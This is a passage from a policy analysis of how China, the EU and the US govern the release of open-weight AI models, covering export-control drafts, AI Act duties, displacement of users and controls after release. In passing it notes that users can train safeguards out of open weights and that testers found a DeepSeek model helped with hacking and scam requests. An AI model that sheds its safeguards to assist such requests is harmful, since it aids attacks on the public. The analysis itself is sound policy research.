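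A developer might therefore find it easier to give its weights to everyone than to a single company. That makes little sense as a way of limiting misuse, but it fits a policy of keeping control over valuable private deals while letting Chinese models spread. Under the current draft, the government would learn of each open release but would not normally examine whether it was safe.

The prohibited list is stricter because the promised easy licences apply only to restricted technology. It includes models trained on China's "core data", a more sensitive category than important data, and AI technology for generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A developer could not lawfully publish such technology from China unless it was already public, since that exemption applies here too. It is uncertain how far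 the entry on malicious code covers a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which defenders also need, is only on the restricted list.

Training abroad raises another difficulty. In answers that IT之家 reprinted, the Ministry of Commerce said the central issue is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Moonshot has relied heavily on computing power outside China, so the finished weights of a Chinese model might never have been in China. The code and methods behind them probably were, and the draft covers those too. The draft would also make licences easy to get for joint research that uses foreign resources, so a developer that trains abroad might face little more than paperwork.

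### Registration, and what followed

The proposed prohibitions and licences have no legal force until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology in the draft. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, authorises someone abroad to use the technology, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

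These requirements suit a contract better than an open release, which has no particular recipient or price. But an open licence authorises people abroad to use a model, and ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a place for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

Publication continued within a week of the announcement, which supports this interpretation. On 22 October, a state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续*. Neither company made any of the four models that ChinaTalk listed as exceeding 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered under the ranking test, for software that runs models faster, or to be safe.

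Registration could still matter a good deal, because officials learn what a company is about to publish and have informal ways to stop it. Their reach can extend to companies that have left China. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk sees the rule on changes of control as a way to write that outcome into export law. Moving a company's headquarters would then not free technology that its staff had developed in China.

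The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal, but this is weak evidence because it also describes the consultation as current and was probably written earlier. The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the new catalogue takes effect, since the catalogue will not cover what is already public.

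### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A free model can count as on the market if the provider supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act's preamble mentions direct downloads as one way of supplying it. A Beijing company that publishes weights for Europeans to download can therefore have duties under European law.

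Providers of most open-weight models have fewer obligations. If anyone may use, modify and redistribute a model, and its weights and basic technical information are public, the provider does not have to prepare the usual documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A foreign provider also does not need to appoint a representative in the EU. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

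Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if large commercial users need a separate licence. Some newer Chinese licences have such terms, so developers who use them would lose the exemption even for ordinary models.

A model with "systemic risk" also loses the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can try to show that its model does not pose it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

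Several leading open-weight models fall below the threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that they took only about half as much computation. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results, size or number of users. But it must decide case by case, and might not do so until after people have downloaded the weights.

Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drew it up for the Commission and published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and to keep any model that exceeds it off the market. They must also choose safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack, taking into account how they will release the model. This is hard to do for an open-weight release, because users can train the safeguards away.

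Signing is voluntary, and the first list of signatories in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The Code also does not require signatories to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As with DeepSeek's policy on publication, each release of a strong model's weights from a country with looser rules therefore reduces what the Code requires of signatories.

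Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a provider to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

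A fine this large would matter to a company that has European customers or, like Moonshot, wants computing capacity in Europe. A developer with no customers, staff or assets there could ignore the Commission more easily. It could also state that it doesn't offer the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market then counts as the provider. The duties therefore fall on a company that the Commission can reach but that had no part in the decision to publish the model.

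### One model under all three

Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion work on each token (a word or part of a word). Training uses 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and token, which gives

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If all 2.5 trillion parameters were used for every token, training on the same data would require 6 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times as many. A rule based on computation can distinguish between the two models, which a rule based on parameters treats alike.

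The example also assumes that the model was not trained on sensitive Chinese data or designed for cyberattacks, and that its licence is fully open. The table compares publishing the weights with keeping them and selling hosted access. The first two rows assume an American developer and the third a Chinese one. The European row applies wherever the developer is based.

| Law | Threshold the model crosses | Publishing the weights | Hosted access for foreign users |
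|---|---|---|---|
| US law, late 2026 | No general threshold | Allowed, unless officials try to stop that developer | Allowed, unless officials issue an order like the one in June |
| AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | None, because training took less than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese draft, if adopted | 2 trillion parameters | Licence needed, with automatic approval expected | Not covered if the servers are in China |
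| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Allowed if the provider meets the systemic-risk duties | The same duties for users in the EU |

Under current law, the Chinese developer would have to register before publishing, while its American competitor would need no federal licence. Either developer would also have to test its model and reduce the model's risks if it offered the model in Europe. A European developer would have the same duties towards the Commission, but would not ordinarily need permission under American or Chinese export rules to publish.

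Ten times as much training computation would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, above every threshold in the table, but publishing the weights would be barely harder. The American rule, if it were still in force, would not cover them, because they would be published. The Chinese draft would still offer an automatic licence, and the European duties would stay the same. California would require the developer to disclose more but would not forbid the release.

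Reducing the model to 1.9 trillion parameters would instead let it pass the Chinese size test, though the ranking test might still cover it. If the same number of parameters stayed active, training would take as much computation as before, so the European duties would still apply. A developer could satisfy one country's law this way without making its model any less dangerous.

### Safety, secrecy and advantage

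These differences reflect what each government is trying to protect. The Diffusion Rule was meant to preserve an American lead and keep advanced models from adversaries. Safety was part of the reasoning, since an adversary might use a model to build weapons, but the rule did not cover published weights. The AI Act is meant to protect people in the EU, who can be harmed as easily by a public model as by a secret one, so its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

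China's draft serves several purposes. The Ministry of Commerce emphasises the danger that hostile groups could use AI against critical systems, and says it wants AI to stay under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also stresses preventing the outflow of core technology. ChinaTalk classes the entry on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and the entries on cyberattacks as protecting state security. The easy licence for open-source releases supports this division, because a government mainly worried about misuse of frontier models would examine public releases most closely.

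A common restraint would require governments to do more than agree on a numerical threshold. They would have to apply their rules to the publication of weights and be willing to refuse it when a model was too dangerous. They would also have to test for roughly the same dangers, so that a model withheld in one country could not be legally released in another. Only the EU now has general rules that could lead to an ordinary frontier model being refused publication on safety grounds, and most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

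China's rules could become stricter for reasons unrelated to safety. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the existing list, says that the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 showed China's confidence that it led the world in them. Publishing weights mainly suits laboratories that are behind, so if Chinese laboratories took the lead, Beijing would have more reason to keep their best models at home, and the catalogue would give it a legal means to do so. American laboratories would then be behind, and their government would have less reason to stop them from publishing.

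## Whether restraint in one country sends users and developers to another

Someone who can't get a model from one country can often get a similar one from another. Opponents of restraint therefore argue that it drives a country's users, and eventually its developers, to foreign competitors. This displacement argument goes further than the futility argument, because a country that loses users and influence could end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

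### The argument and its evidence

If the United States stopped its developers from publishing the weights of strong models, businesses and researchers would still want models they could run on their own machines, and a Chinese laboratory could supply them. As more people adopted its models, the laboratory would gain revenue, skilled staff and influence over technical standards. American authorities would know less about how people were using AI.

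There is good evidence that people turn to Chinese weights when strong American ones are missing. No American law forbids publication, but the leading laboratories keep their best models closed, which leaves much the same gap as a ban would. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that House committees found in November that 60% of American traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

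However, the lack of American weights only partly explains why developers choose Chinese models. Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* likewise attributes Chinese success "largely" to price, and adds that American companies publish weights too irregularly for developers to plan around. Many of these users would choose Chinese models whether or not the law restricted American weights, so a legal restraint would be responsible only for the additional users who switched because of it.

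The evidence that a country that doesn't restrain releases earns much from its new users is weaker. Anyone with servers can host a published model, so Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American firms can sell access to Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The laboratory that trained the model may get nothing from those sales unless its licence requires payment.

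The influence of Chinese open-weight models is easier to document than a shift of users and developers caused by restraint elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that published weights also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a model to optimise their chips for.

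Nobody has shown that restraint makes developers or researchers leave. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but they name no developer that has moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the think tank MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. This shows how much the country could lose, but it isn't evidence that anyone has left.

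China's experience suggests that some regulation is compatible with rapid progress. By the end of 2025, developers there had registered more than 700 models under rules that require a security assessment before a service opens to the public. The rules cover public services in China, not the publication of weights, so China's experience is only limited evidence of what restricting release would do.

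Authorities lose oversight of users when people leave hosted services, whose providers can watch for misuse. If a company ran an American model on its own machines, the developer already couldn't monitor its use, so little changes if the company switches to Chinese weights. A restraint that applies only to weights gives users of hosted services no reason to leave, unlike a restraint on hosted access, which the United States briefly imposed in June 2026.

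### What followed the June directive

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as a model that businesses in any country could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Japan's Sakana also released Fugu Ultra, advertising it as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

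Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the directive, but they give no evidence of when the developers had planned their releases. Training and testing a large model takes months, so Z.ai must have built nearly all of GLM-5.2 before 12 June. It could still have brought the release forward or rewritten the marketing overnight. Rio's model could have taken less work because it started from Qwen, but two days would still be very little time for a city government. Sakana's slogan clearly refers to export controls, but that doesn't show that Sakana built the model because of them.

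The directive probably did more to attract users to these models than to cause their creation. This still supports part of the displacement argument, since a straggler can gain users from a model it would have released anyway, but it would be wrong to blame the directive for GLM-5.2 itself.

It is also unclear how many people switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, but they give no figures for the weeks just before and after the directive. Chinese models had already passed half of global token use in February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, so the directive can't explain their rise to that level. The House committees' August figure doesn't show how many people switched either, because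 it covers only American requests and includes open-weight models from every country.

The clearest effect was on trust. American technology executives were "unnerved", according to a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, and thought the order might undercut the government's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes the State Department expanding Pax Silica, its proposed American-led bloc for AI and chips, while the industry was still dealing with the fallout. In Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), a Turkish commentator concluded that institutions had to move sensitive and critical work to open-weight models.

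People were reacting to the sudden loss of a service they already used. A rule against publishing a future model's weights would take nothing away from existing users, and foreign customers could still reach the model through its developer's servers. The June episode is therefore better evidence about the harm from unpredictable controls on hosted access than about the effects of restraint on release. It even suggests a reason to publish some American weights, since a foreign customer who fears being cut off can keep a downloaded copy.

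### Compressed models and prohibited tools

In April 2026, Gomes made the most systematic case that restricting open weights moves risk instead of reducing it. He expects that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools, countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation.

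Part of his evidence concerns compressed models, which store each weight with less precision so that they fit into less memory, usually with some loss of quality. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run these versions on ordinary computers. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family appeared in February 2026, users could get compressed versions along with official instructions for running the models. Hugging Face held more than two million public models of all kinds by 2025.

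The spread of models that run on a personal computer shows that many people can now leave monitored cloud services, but not that restrictions caused them to leave. These models spread while their developers were free to publish them, so their number can't measure the effect of a restraint. Models this small are usually much weaker than those at the frontier, so they can replace a withheld model for ordinary office work without giving an attacker its most dangerous abilities.

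Gomes also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The parallel is real, because company bans left demand unmet and some employees ignored them. But the figure includes suspicions, and it concerns hosted chatbots banned by employers. It also doesn't compare companies that offered an approved alternative with those that didn't, which is the most important comparison for his argument.

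Gomes's remaining example is chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Some buyers will clearly work hard to evade a restriction. Smugglers have to move chips physically and risk prison, but most businesses that want cheap software would give up or choose something legal. In his conclusion, Gomes also mentions users switching to hosted models in other countries, but he doesn't measure how often they do.

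This evidence makes displacement plausible but does not show how large it is. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain where people have no supervised alternative. He expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep more of these people within reach of auditors, although those determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

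### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't replace a withheld model with one of their own. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Running an existing model is getting much cheaper, but that doesn't give a country the means to train a leading model from scratch.

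Such a country can rent a hosted American model, which Washington may cut off, or download somebody else's weights and adapt them. Singapore, the Emirates and Rio de Janeiro built on Qwen. If American developers published strong weights, these governments would have another option, but they might still prefer Qwen for its price or its performance in their own languages. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) described Chinese open-weight models as widely adopted around the world six months before the June directive.

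A capable model at almost no charge is a gain for an Indian start-up or a ministry in a poor country, whoever trained it, although American critics of restraint usually count this adoption as a loss. Users will be worse off later if they can't easily change suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to win telecoms contracts. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position over a telecoms network it could no longer do without.

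Relying on a downloaded model is only partly like relying on a phone network. A phone network needs spare parts and maintenance from its supplier, while a downloaded model keeps working without them, and its user can often replace it by changing the software around it. Switching is harder once an organisation has trained the model on its own records, tested it for official use and bought hardware that suits it. The user also has to pay for the computing. The IAPP article suggests that this is one reason for China's openness, because Beijing can't afford to host everyone's AI itself.

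### When the supplier turns restrictive

China's draft export controls of October 2026 made foreign dependence on Chinese open models more visible. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. She thinks a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says the draft could leave Indian businesses that use DeepSeek or Qwen unsure about future releases and commercial use. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open weights might be changing.

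A cut-off of Chinese weights would take effect much more slowly than the American cut-off in June. Anthropic's users lost access at once, whereas anyone who had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it. They would miss later versions, including fixes for flaws, and fall further behind as other models improved. But they would have time to find another supplier, provided somebody else was publishing comparable weights.

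China may also restrict releases, which weakens the displacement argument because it assumes that someone will keep publishing weights. In July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described Beijing as considering controls that mirrored the American action against Anthropic. Cheung and Wang expect the most sensitive Chinese models to stay in the country. If both countries withheld their most dangerous models, users who couldn't get the American ones would have nowhere else to go.

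So far, China has prepared for such restraint more than it has practised it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later in July, and the October draft would make licences for open releases easy to get. Pressure for restraint may still grow as Chinese models improve. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile near the frontier, where a model that officials wrongly judged safe would spread worldwide.

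Some American commentators oppose restraint whether China releases its models openly or closes them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights at home would give other countries the lead in open models. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026), written when Beijing seemed ready to close its models, urges Washington to spread American ones instead. Both positions make sense as advice about winning customers, but neither shows that a particular model is safe to publish.

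### Bans, targeted controls and tiers

The industry letter of July 2026 appeared while officials were considering a ban on American use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter while arguing against such a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A ban would keep American companies from adopting Chinese models without replacing them, so the companies would have to pay more or use weaker models.

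Among the letter's signatories, DoorDash uses Chinese models, and the hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks AI can sell access to them. The signatories wanted the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing and to invest in shared training data and testing tools. They also accepted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", so the letter doesn't rule out every restraint. But protections that depend on demonstrated harm could come too late for weights that are already public.

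In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether that government published the weights would not matter, since it might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army.

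Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures would weaken foreign competitors without limiting what American developers may publish, so they avoid the usual reason users and developers turn to another country's models. They would also make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.

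Critics of export controls think they backfire. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip restrictions may have pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its models away. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, also argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's effort. The gap narrowed during three years of restrictions, but this doesn't show how quickly it would have narrowed without them. Moonshot reportedly relies on Nvidia chips outside China, and it expects slower releases without them, which suggests that the controls still cause delays. The controls may both slow Chinese laboratories now and give them more reason to develop their own chips.

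The best answer to the displacement argument is to restrain fewer models. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Amodei also welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models, which would exempt weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Most businesses could then keep using American weights, because they don't need a model that can break into a computer network.

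Whether a restraint reduces harm overall can depend on how dangerous a model must be before the restraint applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad restraint moves 4,000 organisations to foreign models, and each move adds one unit of expected harm because those models have weaker safeguards. The restraint also prevents 3,000 units of harm by delaying people who would misuse the strongest models, so it causes a net 1,000 units of harm. A restraint on only the most dangerous models might move 200 organisations and prevent the same 3,000 units, for a net benefit of 2,800 units.

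The weaker safeguards in this example are realistic. According to Just Security (2026), a DeepSeek model complied with every request that American government testers made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Weaker safeguards matter little to a company that only sorts invoices, but they matter more if the company offers the model to the public, or if somebody who would have given up after a refusal gets an answer.

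The 3,000 units depend on the foreign model lacking the dangerous ability. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, but doesn't show how anyone measured this. British and American testers found GLM-5.2 far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks, which is a different skill. Even if RANE's claim is true, withholding the stronger model could therefore still delay some attackers. This benefit ends once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, but organisations that have switched may stay with their new supplier.

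The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would make tiers more attractive to developers. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' best products not to reveal their secrets.

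The institute believes that such models exist but concedes that the range is narrow. That range could narrow further, because each stronger Chinese release raises the ability an American model needs to win users, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays the same unless defences improve. Eventually, even the weakest model that could compete might be too dangerous to release.

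## What complying states can do after a release elsewhere

A state that restrains its own developers can still act when a laboratory abroad publishes a dangerous model. The laboratory needs chips to train the model, users need a website to download it from, and many of them pay another company to run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a supply or service that developers or users can't easily replace.

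### Chips, rented computing and stronger models

Complying states can intervene first at the training stage. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says Chinese models lag because China's chips are weak and its developers depend on foreign cloud computing. It faults Washington for not making full use of that dependence. For example, IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips through the cloud. A bill from June 2026 would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It would probably achieve less than November's licence requirement for large foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, because reporting would be voluntary and the cloud companies would be reporting their own paying customers.

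Limits on computing power work best against a laboratory that wants to train a very large model. They do nothing about a model that already exists, and some developers get around them. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled goods. Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that NIST, the US standards agency, found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber operations. The listing may have delayed that model, but nobody has shown by how much.

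Most complying states make no advanced chips and rent out little computing power. They rely on the United States and a few other countries to restrict access to both, and those countries may care more about keeping a commercial lead than about preventing misuse.

A follower that relies on distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from. The Atlantic Council suggests that the US government enforce its rules against credential fraud and prosecute theft of trade secrets where the law allows. The companies that run the stronger models can act sooner. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Since followers have reportedly moved on to less protected models, a state would do better to set one standard for all its leading providers.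 Even a good standard affects only future training, because a developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

### Download sites and hosting companies

After publication, a state can order platforms in its territory to remove the weights, but it has to act quickly. People download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Many of those are probably repeat downloads, but a takedown after a month would still leave a great many copies in circulation.

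Complying states sometimes have time to prepare for a release. British and American testers published their first assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. If the results had been alarming enough, the US government could have used those four days to tell American platforms to refuse the files.

A takedown mainly stops people who would use a model only if it were easy to find. Others can download it from a platform in the developer's country. A state could instead leave the files up and require platforms to check who downloads them, but Just Security opposes export controls on open models partly because such checks would destroy "the core of open access".

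Companies that host a released model for others are a better target for regulation. A host can supervise its customers as the developer of a closed model does, which restores much of the oversight lost when the weights were published. A state can require this supervision from every host in its territory, whoever trained the model, and most lawful users would hardly notice.

Much lawful use already goes through such companies. Zhipu (Z.ai) offers its models on Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times. Airbnb said it runs Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

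Attackers can avoid hosts in complying states by using one abroad. They can also rent bare machines and install the model themselves. The company renting out the machines knows who is paying and for how many chips, but may not know which model is running or what it is being used for.

### How a model's size affects control

Whether users need a provider at all depends mostly on how much memory the model takes up. At 4 bits per parameter, each parameter takes half a byte. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, then needs

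2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Many AI chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take up 17.5 of them, or eighteen in practice. A working service needs more, because it also has to store the text it is processing and answer many people at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds them |
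|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 chips of 80 gigabytes |
| 750 billion | 375 gigabytes | 5 chips of 80 gigabytes |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 chip of 80 gigabytes |
| 24 billion | 12 gigabytes | A personal computer with 16 gigabytes |

Eighteen chips would cost $576,000 without servers, at about $32,000 each, the price implied by Solaiman and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek v3. Few people can pay that, but renting all eighteen would cost only $54 an hour, assuming $3 an hour per chip. A model's size therefore protects people more by forcing most misusers to rent from a company that a state can regulate than by making misuse expensive.

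A state agency or a rich criminal group can buy its own machines instead of renting them. A user can also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips, and put up with very slow answers. Slow answers might be good enough for one difficult question about biology, but they would be a serious handicap in a network attack that takes the model thousands of steps.

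Once someone has downloaded a model that fits in 16 gigabytes, no company can notice what they are using it to prepare. The police can still investigate any crime afterwards.

The hardware needed to run a capable model can also shrink. Storing each parameter in 2 bits instead of 4 would halve the memory again, though usually with a clear loss of quality. Newer models also do more with fewer parameters. If Z.ai's claim for its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 is right, an ability that recently required around eighteen chips now requires five, which fit in a single server.

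The rate of this shrinkage determines how long hosts remain useful as a point of control. Suppose the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every year. In just under seven years, an ability that takes 2.8 trillion parameters today would take 24 billion, few enough to run on a personal computer. If the number fell to a third of its previous value each year, this would take a little over four years. Both rates are assumptions, and some abilities may never fit into so small a model.

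### What a ban on foreign weights would require

A state could go further and forbid everyone in its territory to use certain foreign weights. It would first have to decide what counts as a foreign model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen family is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Anysphere's coding model and Singapore's national model also build on Chinese weights. A ban that covered such derivatives would affect domestic and allied products, but anyone could evade a ban that exempted them by training the foreign weights a little further.

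The state would also have to recognise a banned model under another name. According to Uren, DoorDash checks its model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A hash can confirm that a file is an exact copy, but changing a single weight changes the hash completely. An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of the numbers close to their original values. But with most products, outsiders can see only the model's answers, and similar answers don't prove that two models share weights, because one may have learned from the other's outputs.

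*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees want a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. That would help a bank find out which models its suppliers use, but only if the suppliers know and answer honestly. Even the number of users is uncertain, because OpenRouter's figures leave out every company that runs a model on its own machines.

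The committees argue for acting before American companies become dependent. They point to Congress's $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment from American networks, and warn that altered copies of a model are much harder to trace than equipment. The comparison supports early action, but Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It cites American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

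A strictly enforced American ban would also deny Chinese open-weight models to security teams and independent researchers. Rosenquist points out in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that the open-weight model Hugging Face turned to after the July attack was Chinese. A ban would have denied the company that model in an emergency. DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, which they can do only in part from outside a closed system.

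In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) defends a much narrower ban, on models that have failed a safety assessment. He calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea". He answers the objection that criminals would ignore the law by arguing that governments usefully ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them.

MacCarthy is right that a ban can work without stopping everyone. But child abuse images are illegal in most countries, so distributors have few places to share them openly, whereas a laboratory that publishes a model lawfully at home could keep the files on a public website, with instructions. MacCarthy identifies companies and servers outside American jurisdiction as the main enforcement problem, and looks to cooperation with China to solve it. His narrower ban is still the better version, since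 hosts would know exactly which models to refuse and most lawful users would lose nothing. In the United States it would also need safeguards for free speech, which Vagle thinks any licensing system should have even while the status of weights remains unsettled.

So far, American officials have preferred to control what the government buys. A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. MeriTalk describes a bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, that would extend the exclusion to other companies with ties to foreign adversaries. House committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has considered requiring private companies to disclose their use of Chinese models,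 in the hope that embarrassment would discourage it. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

These measures may protect agencies and customers from a model that leaks data or has hidden faults, though Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks. The measures do not hinder a criminal who has a private copy of the model.

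### Defences that need no foreign consent

A state can't retrieve private copies, but it can make them less useful to attackers. It can start by testing what a foreign model can do. Once the weights are public, government testers can remove the safeguards and examine the model as an attacker would use it, which they can't do through a hosted service. Banks, hospitals and software companies can then use the results to decide what to prepare for. The Atlantic Council recommends common evaluation standards with European and other democratic allies, which would also help countries that can't afford their own testing body.

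A test at release shows the minimum a model can do, because others may later improve it with more training or better tools. The test can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

If the complying states have the stronger laboratories, they can use the lag to prepare. During those few months, defenders with early access to a closed model can look for the flaws that an open model will soon be able to find. How much they achieve depends on how fast they deploy their defences, as in the model of the defender-first window. Early access also needs to include a version of the closed model that verified security teams can use without constant refusals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping both open and proprietary models available so that defensive tools can spread widely. Small organisations probably have the most to gain from open models,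 since early-access programmes tend to start with large companies.

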